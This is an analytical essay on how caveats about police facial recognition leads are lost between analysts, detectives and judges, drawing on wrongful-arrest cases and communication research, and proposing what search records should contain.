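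Lynch sought the photos of the other candidates to challenge the result. The ACLU says he was denied the pretrial disclosure he needed to challenge the system and how police had used it. The ACLU presents his case as part of a pattern of wrongful arrests, but unlike in Reid's case, the authorities did not withdraw the accusation.

The other candidates' photos could have helped either side. If one of those candidates looked as much like the seller as Lynch did, jurors would have seen that the analyst had chosen between similar faces. If none came close, the photos would have strengthened the case against Lynch. He could not say which was true because he had never seen them. The detectives had not seen them either, and the analyst who picked Lynch was the only person in the case known to have looked at them.

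## Why the caveats are lost

The analyst in Lynch's case gave officers her conclusion without the photos behind it. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958), a classic study of how large organizations work, calls this uncertainty absorption. Someone draws an inference from evidence, then passes on only the inference. The next person can accept or reject it but has little chance of correcting it, because they can't see the evidence.

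All organizations leave out facts when they pass information on, and they could hardly function otherwise. A detective with a dozen open cases can't study 243 photos for each, and Michigan had a sensible reason for making its examiners choose a single name. The omissions cause problems when a later reader needs a fact the sender left out.

March and Simon's idea fits the search for Robert Williams well. Coulson reduced a poor image, a ninth-place candidate and two conflicting lists to one name, and Detroit police could not have reconstructed the lists from her report. The idea also fits the second warrant against Randal Quran Reid, because the Baton Rouge detective had only another agency's conclusion about him.

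Uncertainty absorption explains less when the receiver had the evidence. Legg had the Clearview report on Qeyeon Tolbert when he swore his affidavit. Lyons told Tapia that Nijeer Parks was a "possible hit" and gave him the score. Detectives Legg and Tapia each made the result sound firmer when they wrote to a judge. They were absorbing uncertainty too, but the term only describes what they did and doesn't explain why they dropped the caveats and kept the name.

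### Surer at a distance

People who receive a lead may drop its caveats because they trust the software more than people closer to it do. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) drew on his research into nuclear missile guidance systems to argue that the people who build a technology know its weak points, while those who only use it tend to be surer of it. People who oppose the technology, or have no stake in it, are the least sure. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers therefore dips in the middle, and he called this dip the certainty trough. The graph is a sketch of a tendency rather than a plot of measurements, and it comes from outside policing.

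Detroit's handling of the Robert Williams case follows the pattern. Coulson, who ran the search, used the words "viable candidate". Bussa, who had no training in face recognition, wrote "hit". Captain Cox could see that the picture was poor but thought the software might handle it better than a person could. In North Dakota, Fargo's police sought charges against Angela Lipps, but West Fargo's police, who had run the search, did not.

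People's caution about face search seems to depend more on knowing how a search can fail than on being near the software. Detroit's police chief was far from the software, and he said publicly that it would nearly always be wrong if officers used it alone. The Jacksonville analyst was close to it and named Lynch as the likely perpetrator, though she testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. An analyst can run searches for years without learning how they can fail. Clearview, which makes its own software, advertised it to officers as "100% accurate". A company's engineers may be more cautious than its sales staff, but officers mostly hear from the sales staff.

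### What people leave out when they pass on a message

Caveats can also disappear without anyone being overconfident. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment reported in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025). In it, 540 people listened to forecasts about house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue, then recorded voice messages passing on what they had heard. The researchers varied whether a forecast predicted a rise or a fall and, separately, how reliable it sounded. Some speakers cited good sources and were "highly confident", for example, while others hesitated and admitted they knew little.

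Another 1,510 people heard either an original forecast or someone's retelling of it, then judged what the forecaster had predicted and how reliable the prediction was. The researchers could then measure how much of the original difference between two forecasts survived the retelling:

share lost = 1 − (difference listeners perceived after the retelling / difference they perceived in the originals)

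The difference fell from 1.37 to 0.88 standard deviations for the prediction itself, a loss of just over a third, and from 1.18 to 0.12 for reliability, a loss of about 90%. Most people's messages did not mention reliability. Longer messages didn't help, because they mostly added detail about the forecaster's arguments.

Stating the reliability as a number didn't help either. In a further test, forecasters said they were 10% or 90% confident. Only about a quarter of the people retelling the forecast repeated that figure, and the retellings still lost 89% of the reliability information, compared with 13% of the prediction.

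Graeber and colleagues found that reliability information was lost because it did not come to mind while people were speaking. People rated reliability about as useful to pass on as the prediction, and they could describe it accurately when asked afterwards. They did not find it harder to convey, and 62% of those given the choice preferred to be paid for conveying reliability. When the researchers put a reminder in large red type on the recording screen, the loss of reliability information fell to 39%, but the loss of the prediction rose to 53%, perhaps because talking more about reliability left less room for the prediction.

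People also rarely ask each other how reliable their information is. In a collection of recorded British conversations, researchers used a language model to find 19,863 questions about things the other speaker could know only secondhand. Two of those questions asked how certain the answer was or where it came from. This makes Scott O'Connell's alleged failure to ask Sergeant Walters about the other candidates in Robert Dillon's case look less unusual, although a detective has more reason to ask than someone chatting at home.

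Forgetting could explain why Sean Adams, a bank investigator, mentioned face recognition in his first memo about Kimberlee Williams but left it out of another ten days later. He had no obvious reason to hide it. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for Legg's affidavit, because he wrote it on the day he received the report and could have looked at the report again, while the volunteers were speaking from memory.

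Professionals also lose caveats in writing. Graeber and colleagues cite a review by RAND, an American research institute, of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The reviewers found that several qualifiers disappeared when the estimate became an executive summary, and that officials treated its conclusions as more definite the further the draft moved up the chain of command.

### Do messages become more certain?

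The volunteers' retellings made unreliable forecasts sound more reliable and reliable ones less so, and listeners gave both about the same weight. On average, the forecasts sounded no more reliable than before. If police lose caveats in the same way, the facts that make a search result strong should sometimes be lost too.

Officers also seem to leave out details that support a match. The officer who reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles did not mention that photos of Miles had filled the first five places in one search. Legg left out his colleagues' comparison of the store's stills with other pictures of Tolbert, though it would have helped him get the warrant. Omissions like these rarely lead to a wrongful arrest, so the best-known cases are ones where weak results were presented as stronger than they were.

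But some officers did more than omit a caveat. Tapia wrote that the man on the fake license and Parks were "the same person", which Lyons had not said. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) offer a possible explanation in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read news articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and described its benefits and harms to the second, who told the third, and so on.

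Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next stage, and only three reached the end, all of them altered. The speakers' opinions survived better. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements and keep the alarming ones, which then influenced the next listener. The link between a speaker's opinion and what they dropped was real but weak (a correlation of 0.25).

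The alleged omissions in Dillon's case look more like selection than forgetting. O'Connell had told Dillon he was convinced Dillon was guilty, and the facts he allegedly left out of the warrant application, such as Dillon's denial and the license plate search, all weakened the case against him. Someone who had simply forgotten facts would probably have left out some incriminating ones too. O'Connell may have deliberately hidden the facts that didn't fit, or he may have stopped thinking they mattered.

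In Moussaïd and colleagues' chains, no category of information was significantly more likely to disappear than another. But they did not compare claims with statements about how reliable the claims were, so their result doesn't directly contradict the experiment on forecasts.

Language models also lose caveats, although they have no suspect in mind or case to close. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story through a chain of 100 fresh copies of the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash, each of which had to pass on the important parts. They ran the chain 100 times. The city's name survived every run, while hedged statements, such as a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase", typically lasted about one step. The story contained only two hedges, so this is thin evidence about hedges in general, but it suggests that condensing a text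 can be enough to remove them.

In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed similar, moderate confidence. As with the spoken forecasts, the tentative versions had become firmer and the overconfident ones more cautious. Readers in their study found relayed texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

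None of these experiments involved police, but together they make it likely that officers would lose many caveats even if they were all honest and wanted to pass them on.

### How readers understand a caveat

A caveat that reaches the reader can still fail if the reader misunderstands it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed statements from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public. The statements used phrases such as "very likely" and "unlikely", for which US intelligence agencies have official ranges. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The researchers asked readers what probabilities they thought the writers had in mind, then measured how well the answers matched the official ranges.

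Average agreement was 32% when readers saw the words alone and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside the phrase. Putting the ranges in a linked table, or in a box that appeared when readers hovered over the phrase, helped much less. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, readers opened such a table only one time in eight.

Caveats are often kept separate from the search result. New Jersey printed its warning on the request form, Michigan kept the rating of Williams's image in its own files, and Clearview puts some of its limits in a code of conduct. A detective who has a name and a photo may never look at any of these.

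Adding a number helps only if it measures what the reader is trying to judge. The ranges in brackets did this because they were probabilities. The "93%" in Dillon's case was a similarity score, so placing it next to his name made a misunderstanding more likely. Even a careful reader can't tell from "investigative lead only" whether the candidate has a 10% or a 90% chance of being the right person.

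Professional experience does not prevent such mistakes. *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals* (2020) describes a test in which 269 people, including police detectives, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges, read fingerprint reports that expressed their conclusions in different ways. They answered about a quarter of the questions about the reports incorrectly, and generally overestimated how well they had understood the reports. People who think they have understood a report have little reason to phone the examiner about it.

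This is the only one of these experiments that tested people who work in criminal justice, but it used fingerprints, not face searches. Most participants underestimated the strength of one kind of weak conclusion, so the mistakes did not all favor the prosecution. A detective given a vague caveat can therefore discard a good lead as well as trust a bad one.

### Whose job it is to check

Officers, even honest ones, also have reasons to prefer a short, firm message. A judge can act on "the suspect was identified as Nijeer Parks". If the application had said that Parks was one of several men who resembled a blurry photo, the judge would probably have asked for more evidence, and the detective would have had to find it.

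It is hard to say how much this preference matters, because no officer in these cases has publicly admitted to strengthening a result for that reason. Legg's omissions included facts that would have helped him, so haste may explain them better. Graeber and colleagues also found that even when they told people that their bonus depended equally on conveying the prediction and its reliability, the messages still lost 65% of the information about reliability, compared with 40% of the information about the prediction.

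Dividing the work among several offices can make matters worse, because each may rely on another to do the checking. Prairie Public reported that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted his detectives had overlooked steps in the Lipps case and added, "It still went to the state's attorney's office and was reviewed." West Fargo's chief, Pete Nielsen, described what his department had shared as "intelligence information", according to WDAY Radio's *West Fargo Police Chief clarifies involvement in Lipps case*. Whoever receives information under that label is left to check it. Fargo police did not contact Lipps before her arrest, according to PPC Land.

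A made-up example shows the danger. Suppose a detective, a prosecutor and a judge each independently catch half of all weak cases. Only one weak case in eight gets past all three. If each of them relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only one in ten, the share that gets through is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

Three relaxed reviewers would then do worse than one careful reviewer who misses half the errors. Fargo has since added a stage at which a supervisor can suggest further steps before a case goes to prosecutors. That will help if the supervisor looks at the search itself, but it could also lead the detective to check less carefully, expecting the supervisor to catch any errors.

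### Careless people or a badly designed chain

The table sorts the caveats in the main cases by what happened to them. "Sent but dropped" means that someone had the caveat but left it out when writing to the next person. "Received but disregarded" means that someone had it but acted as if it did not matter. Some entries, especially for Dillon, are allegations that no court has tested, and Tolbert may be the right man.

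| Case | Caveat never sent | Sent but dropped | Received but disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Ninth place, poor image, second list without him | "Lead only" warning, missing from the detective's summary | Call for further evidence, met only by a witness who had seen the video |
| Nijeer Parks | None established | "Possible hit" and the form's warning | Instruction to confirm the result with other evidence |
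| Robert Dillon | Other candidates, image quality, "lead only" | License plate result and "regular customer" remark | His denial and his home 300 miles away |
| Angela Lipps | Apparently, that the search used only the ID photo | "Similar features", if West Fargo used those words at the time | Unclear |
| Kimberlee Williams | Who ran the search, and how | The bank's mention of face recognition | Records that showed no ties to Maryland |
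| Randal Quran Reid | To Baton Rouge, possibly that software had supplied his name | Use of Clearview, replaced by "a credible source" | Unclear |
| Qeyeon Tolbert | None established | "Likely match" and Clearview's warning | Disputed |
| Zuhdi Ahmed | Why the fire marshal chose him | The 335 results, which took months to reach prosecutors | The number of other results |

Every row has an entry in the middle column, although the one for Lipps depends on what West Fargo originally wrote. In almost every case, somebody had a caveat and failed to pass it on. This supports the view that individual officers were negligent. Lipps's lawyers say Fargo's police "did not undertake basic investigative efforts" before seeking the warrant, MPR News reported. O'Connell could have emailed Walters, and Tapia could have waited for the fingerprint results.

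Some people in these chains could not have done much better by being more careful. The Baton Rouge detective may not have known that software had produced Reid's name. The officers who arrested Reid had no footage to compare him with. Bussa had no training, and the report he received on Robert Williams lacked the facts in the first column. Even an excellent detective would have had to know to ask for them. Zibolski called Fargo's failure "a big training issue", and detectives don't decide what training their department provides.

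Most of the officers in the table, who come from eight states, left out similar things. This is weaker evidence of bad design than it may seem, since these cases became known because something went wrong, and someone was bound to have made a mistake in each. The Washington Post's records are better evidence. In 15 of the 23 departments it could assess, police had made arrests on uncorroborated results. A few careless detectives could explain eight cases, but they are a poor explanation for a practice found in most of the departments examined.

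Individuals still made a difference. Detective Mengedoht in Maryland questioned how the bank had identified Kimberlee Williams, while others accepted the identification. His warning came after a colleague in another county had already filed charges, and nothing in the process had required anyone to ask sooner. Caveats probably go missing so often because the process is badly designed, but some of the arrests that followed resulted from negligence. If the allegations about O'Connell are true, a better email from Walters would have helped him, but it would not have excused him for leaving out the license plate result.

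### The leads that nobody counts

The table can't show how often a missing caveat leads to a wrongful arrest. If police left caveats out of 90% of all warrant applications based on face searches, about 90% of wrongful arrests would involve a missing caveat even if the omissions did no harm. To measure the harm, researchers would need to know how often police left caveats out when they had the right person, and nobody has collected that information.

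The known cases may also make police look more careless than they usually are. Parks had money transfer records, Reid had phone records and Lipps had bank records, all placing them elsewhere. People with such records are more likely to clear their names and sue, but theirs are also the cases where police could most easily have found the mistake. Someone who was at home alone during the crime is harder for a careful detective or a defense lawyer to clear, so that case is less likely to become public.

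Police and vendors reply that officers follow up most leads properly, and they may be right. The New York and Anne Arundel police both say they require more than a face search result before an arrest. Clearview's founder points to crimes the software has helped solve, and several agencies have confirmed using it in child exploitation investigations. The Post's figures also give the reply some support. The paper reported uncorroborated arrests in 15 of the 23 departments it assessed, and even in those 15, such arrests may have been a small share of all the leads.

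The number of searches also seems to support the reply. US police had run nearly a million Clearview searches by March 2023, according to the company's chief executive. Three years later, the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests had only 15 cases, some of which involved other software. If even one search in 100 had led to an arrest, there would have been almost 10,000 arrests. But the one in 100 is a guess, and nobody knows how many wrongful arrests are missing from the list.

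West Fargo's handling of Lipps's name is the best-documented example of a lead that police did not overstate. According to WDAY Radio, Nielsen said that his officers had asked the department's own intelligence unit to run the search. The result therefore passed between at least two groups inside the department, but West Fargo did not treat a resemblance as enough to seek charges. Its detectives said they lacked the evidence to charge anyone, so they may have stopped because the rest of the case was weak, not because they distrusted the software.

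Fargo's police may have had other evidence, but CNN could not establish what it was, according to a report carried by KION, a California television station. The public learned of West Fargo's restraint only because Fargo had Lipps arrested. If both departments had dropped the lead, no warrant, lawsuit or news story would have followed, and nobody would have counted the decision as a success.

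## What a search record must carry to keep the uncertainty visible

The most useful details for agencies to record about a face search are those that would have given someone a reason to doubt the result in the known cases. In Fargo, a labeled copy of the ID photo would have given detectives such a reason.

### Details that would have raised doubts

The record needs the exact image used for the search, labeled with its source, and the original beside it if anyone edited it. With the original, a judge could have seen how much Seamus Lyons had to edit the license photo that led to Nijeer Parks.

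Editing tools have made the original image more important, because a sharpened face can contain detail that the camera never captured. NIST (2026) warns that generative AI tools offering "Increased Resolution" produce appealing pictures, and notes that under current standards, examiners should base their final opinion on the original.

The record must include the date of the candidate's photo. The search for Robert Williams returned an expired license photo but not his newer one. According to the ACLU, the detective then put the newer photo in the lineup. But nobody had told police that the software had searched a gallery containing that photo and failed to return it. *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023), which a former assistant police chief wrote for Williams's lawsuit, argues that a lead may be particularly unreliable when it doesn't point to the person's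 most recent picture.

The record should name the person who ran the search, not just the agency that forwarded the result. That would have given the Maryland detectives someone to call about Kimberlee Williams. It would also have shown which New York police unit found Trevis Williams.

The reviewer's experience matters too. Ryan Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, cites a 2018 study of professional face reviewers. Those who handled one to ten comparisons a day made errors 24% of the time, compared with 10% for those who handled more than 50.

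The record should give the search settings as well as the gallery and the software. An operator can generally set both the number of candidates to return and the threshold, according to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025). If a report shows only that a search returned 50 people, a reader can't tell whether 50 faces passed a threshold or the operator asked for 50.

Rank and scores show whether the candidate stood out. In a sample list on one of Grother's slides, the top three scores are 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, so the first two candidates are almost level and the third is far behind. A threshold of 3.0 would remove the second candidate, and a report of "one candidate above the threshold" would make the first look like the only serious possibility. An analyst who uses a threshold should also report any candidates just below it that the system can display.

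The reviewer should record which features they compared, which they couldn't see and why they preferred this candidate to the next best. *Facing the Facts*, an article for police officers, tells investigators to note any facial landmarks they relied on. Michigan's examiner noted them for Williams, but not for the people she rejected.

The record should list every other search the sender knows about, with the image, gallery and outcome of each. In Francisco Arteaga's case, that would have put New Jersey's "no matches" next to New York's "possible match". The record should also distinguish an agency that searched and found nobody from one that never replied.

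### What current rules ask for

*Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2022), a draft from OSAC, the federal forensic standards body, comes closest to recommending all of this. It is meant for both investigative leads and court reports. A version has been on OSAC's registry of recommended standards since February 2024, according to NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* page. Use is voluntary, and according to NIST's *OSAC Registry* page, proposed standards may still change. ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2024), the version meant for formal publication, was due for another vote.

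Detroit's rules come from the settlement agreement in Robert Williams's lawsuit, which is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The third set is the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), dated March 25, the day after Fargo's chief admitted the mistake over the photos. The table shows what each document expressly calls for.

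| Detail | OSAC draft | Detroit | Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image searched | Yes, with any edits | Yes, original and edited | No |
| Who searched | Agency and examiner | Examiner, second examiner and supervisor | Agency |
| Gallery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software | In the searching agency's own files | Vendor only | No |
| Threshold | Only to explain the number of candidates | No | No |
| Number of candidates | Yes | Yes | Number of leads only |
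| Rank | Yes, unless the list was in random order | No | No |
| Scores | No | No | No |
| Reviewer's reasons | Yes | Faults in the image, but not reasons for the choice | No |
| Date of candidate's photo | If available | Yes, and dates of their other photos in the gallery | No |
| Searches that found nobody | The agency's own | The examiner tells the requester | Yes |

Detroit's form would have improved the report on Williams considerably. Detectives would have read that the image was poor, that his photo was old, that the gallery held a newer one and that the search returned 243 photos. But the form would not have shown that he ranked ninth, or that he was missing from a second algorithm's list.

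The warning on the form is also better than the one Michigan used because it explains how a name could be wrong. It says a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database.

Detroit also controls where the record goes. Detectives must attach the lead report to any warrant request that names the candidate. If prosecutors charge anyone in a case where police used face recognition, the detective must give them the forms, which may then reach the defense, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). An examiner who passes on a result by phone or in person must note who received it, when and how. The department must keep its log of searches for at least a year, which may be too short, since Kimberlee Williams was arrested 18 months after the fraud.

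Fargo's policy requires officers to name the agency that ran the search. With that rule, commanders would have learned about West Fargo's system, but detectives still wouldn't have known which photo West Fargo had searched. The policy addresses that problem indirectly, by saying that officers should submit all the images from an incident and may send them only to approved intelligence centers. But if a center uses one of five images to find someone, the officer's report doesn't have to say which one.

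The number of leads is also much less informative than the number of candidates, since an examiner who looks at 243 faces and passes on one has produced one lead. Fargo requires officers to document every search, including those that find nobody, but it also requires them to purge "unmatched" images on the usual records schedule. A later reader may therefore be unable to check whether a search failed because the picture was bad.

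Professional groups have mostly focused on the warning. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) has more than 50 members, including police forces, intelligence agencies and companies that sell the software, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. It accepted comments on a draft guide to investigative leads until May 2026. As Fitzgerald quotes it, the draft requires a disclaimer that the result "is not a positive identification", and tells police not to rely on an eyewitness as the only corroboration. SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, goes a little further with its 2022 position that examiners should state the strength of a comparison on a standardized scale.

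A report by big-city police chiefs also recommended specific documentation of leads and the collection of data on how investigations turned out, according to Biometric Update.

The Washington Post found only seven states with laws that explicitly require disclosure to defendants. One sentence saying that police used the software can satisfy a bare duty to disclose. In Tybear Miles's case, New Jersey's Supreme Court set a more useful minimum that includes the photos the search returned. Even a strong disclosure rule helps only after someone is charged, and only if the analyst kept the results. The Minnesota analyst who picked Gerald Archambault did not keep them.

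### One name, a list, a score or a scale

A complete file is too long for most readers, so someone has to choose what goes at the top. There are five common ways to state the result.

| Format | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One name | Whom to investigate | Hides close rivals |
| Full candidate list | Who else looked similar | Lets a detective pick whoever suits the case, and brings more innocent people under suspicion |
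| Similarity score | How alike the software found two photos | Looks like a probability |
| Verbal scale | How strong the reviewer thinks the likeness is | Readers may understand the words differently |
| Likelihood ratio | How far the result should shift the odds | Needs test data from similar searches |

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Opinions* (2023) gives a five-category verbal scale, from "Strong Support for Different Source" through "Inconclusive" to "Strong Support for Common Source". "Source" means the person in the photo. "Support for Common Source" means that the similarities and differences are more probable if the photos show one person than if they show two. The guide bars the word "identification" from such scales, a rule that would have excluded much of the wording in these cases.

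The scale suits a comparison of two photos better than a search result, because a search picks out the closest lookalikes from a whole gallery. An examiner who forgets this could in good faith report "strong support" for a match with someone who only looks similar. OSAC also acknowledges that there is limited research on whether examiners apply the categories consistently and how laypeople interpret them.

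OSAC allows examiners to give a numerical likelihood ratio if they describe the statistical model behind it. A properly calibrated ratio is the most informative of the five formats, but the chance that the candidate is the right person also depends on the odds before the comparison. A ratio of 20 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 5 to 1, an 83% chance, but turns odds of 1 to 100 into only 1 to 5, a 17% chance. The detective usually knows more than the analyst about what affects the starting odds, such as whether the candidate lives nearby, so the two have to combine what they know.

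### Should detectives see the scores?

Readers easily mistake similarity scores for probabilities, which is a good reason to hide them. The people who would have to explain the scores may not understand them either. According to Tarrant, Detroit analyst Nathan Howell testified that he did not know what the similarity score was. Andrew Rutebuka, who managed the unit, did not know what it meant, and the state police had to explain that it was out of 1,000. A detective given only the number "663" by that office could not have learned much by asking about it.

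But hiding the score does not prevent overconfidence. In March 2017, Detroit sergeant Matthew Fulgenzi asked an analyst how to describe a face search in his case, and whether there was "a level of accuracy". The analyst told him to "just say that he was in the top scoring row", and explained that the first of the three rows had the highest accuracy. The analyst was presenting a position on a screen as a measure of accuracy. The scores would at least have let Fulgenzi see whether the man stood out from the others in his row.

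Fulgenzi's question was sensible, and the analyst had information that could have helped answer it. The score in Parks's case was also useful later, because lawyers could compare it with Lyons's phrase "high number hit".

The best compromise is to keep all the scores in the record and never send one on its own. A detective can understand "third of 50, just behind two other men" without knowing the scoring scale. If the agency has tested its system on similar images, it can add how often candidates with such a score were the wrong person. If it hasn't, it should say so. The reviewer can still compare the faces without seeing scores or ranks if someone adds them to the report afterward. OSAC's documentation guide allows for lists in random order, which would keep a high rank from influencing reviewers.

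### The "93% match" rewritten

In Robert Dillon's case, Scott O'Connell's notes say the photos had gone through "a facial recognition program", which "revealed a 93% match on facial features". Below is a reply Sergeant Walters could have sent instead. The 93% figure, the date of the bulletin, the description of the photos and the lack of a second reviewer come from the ACLU's complaint. Everything in italics is invented, because the real details are not public.

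> I searched the two photos from your November 27 bulletin. Both are poor. The man's face is turned away and partly in shadow, and they look like photos of a screen. Please send a frame taken directly from the footage if you have one. The first photo returned *50 candidates* from *about 30 million Florida license and booking photos*. *I set no threshold*, so the software would have returned *50* faces even if this man isn't in the collection. Robert Dillon ranked *third*, with a similarity score of 93%. The two men above him scored *95% and 94%*. The score is not the chance that he is the man in your photo. *The second photo returned another 50 people, and Dillon was not among them.* I chose Dillon because *his mouth and jaw looked closest. I could not compare the ears or hairline.* Nobody else has checked my choice. The software was *ExampleFace 4.2*, and Dillon's photo is from *2016*. I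 have attached both photos as I searched them, and *both lists*. Dillon is someone to look into, but I have not identified him as the man in your photos.

This takes about a minute to read, and Walters would have had nearly all of it on his screen. It also includes a request for a better image. Making that request might have been the most useful thing Walters could do, since O'Connell had the footage.

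If the invented numbers in the reply had instead shown Dillon ranked first for both photos, far ahead of everyone else, O'Connell would have had good reason to take the lead more seriously. A fuller record should help detectives recognize strong results as well as weak ones.

O'Connell would still have had to shorten the message for a judge. One honest version is "Software returned 50 people who resembled a poor image of the man, and an officer chose Robert Dillon, who ranked third." Because the limits are in the same sentence as the name, anyone who copies the name will at least see them. Placing an explanation beside the phrase it explained also helped readers of intelligence reports.

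### What a fuller record cannot do

New Jersey's request form carried a warning in capitals, and police still arrested Parks. Detroit's 2019 policy, quoted in a letter from the ACLU of Maryland, had a similar warning. The letter also lists a 2023 lawsuit against the city by a woman named Woodruff over another arrest. A detective who sees the same warning on every result may stop noticing it.

Specific facts should be harder to ignore, but people can still ignore them. Sergeant Tapia had the score and the words "possible hit", and still replied "that's him". A form also can't help when nobody fills it in, as with a tip from an anonymous CrimeDex user.

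Longer records may even make the important facts harder to notice. Detroit prints three paragraphs of warnings on every page of its three-page form. An analyst who must fill in 20 boxes may give less thought to the two or three that matter in a particular case. Similarly, the volunteers who were reminded to mention a forecast's reliability passed on less of the forecast itself.

Those volunteers were not police officers, and neither of OSAC's guides cites a test of whether fuller records change what detectives do. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by giving detectives the same case file with either a one-line result or a full record, varying whether the candidate was the right person, and counting how many detectives sought a warrant.

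Detroit's experience will be harder to interpret. The settlement required an audit of past arrests, but only those up to August 2023, before the department introduced its new forms. Comparing arrests before and after the forms wouldn't isolate their effect either, because the same agreement contains other rules that could prevent wrongful arrests. It requires independent evidence before a lineup, bars police from showing witnesses the photo that the software found, and requires two senior officers to approve each arrest.
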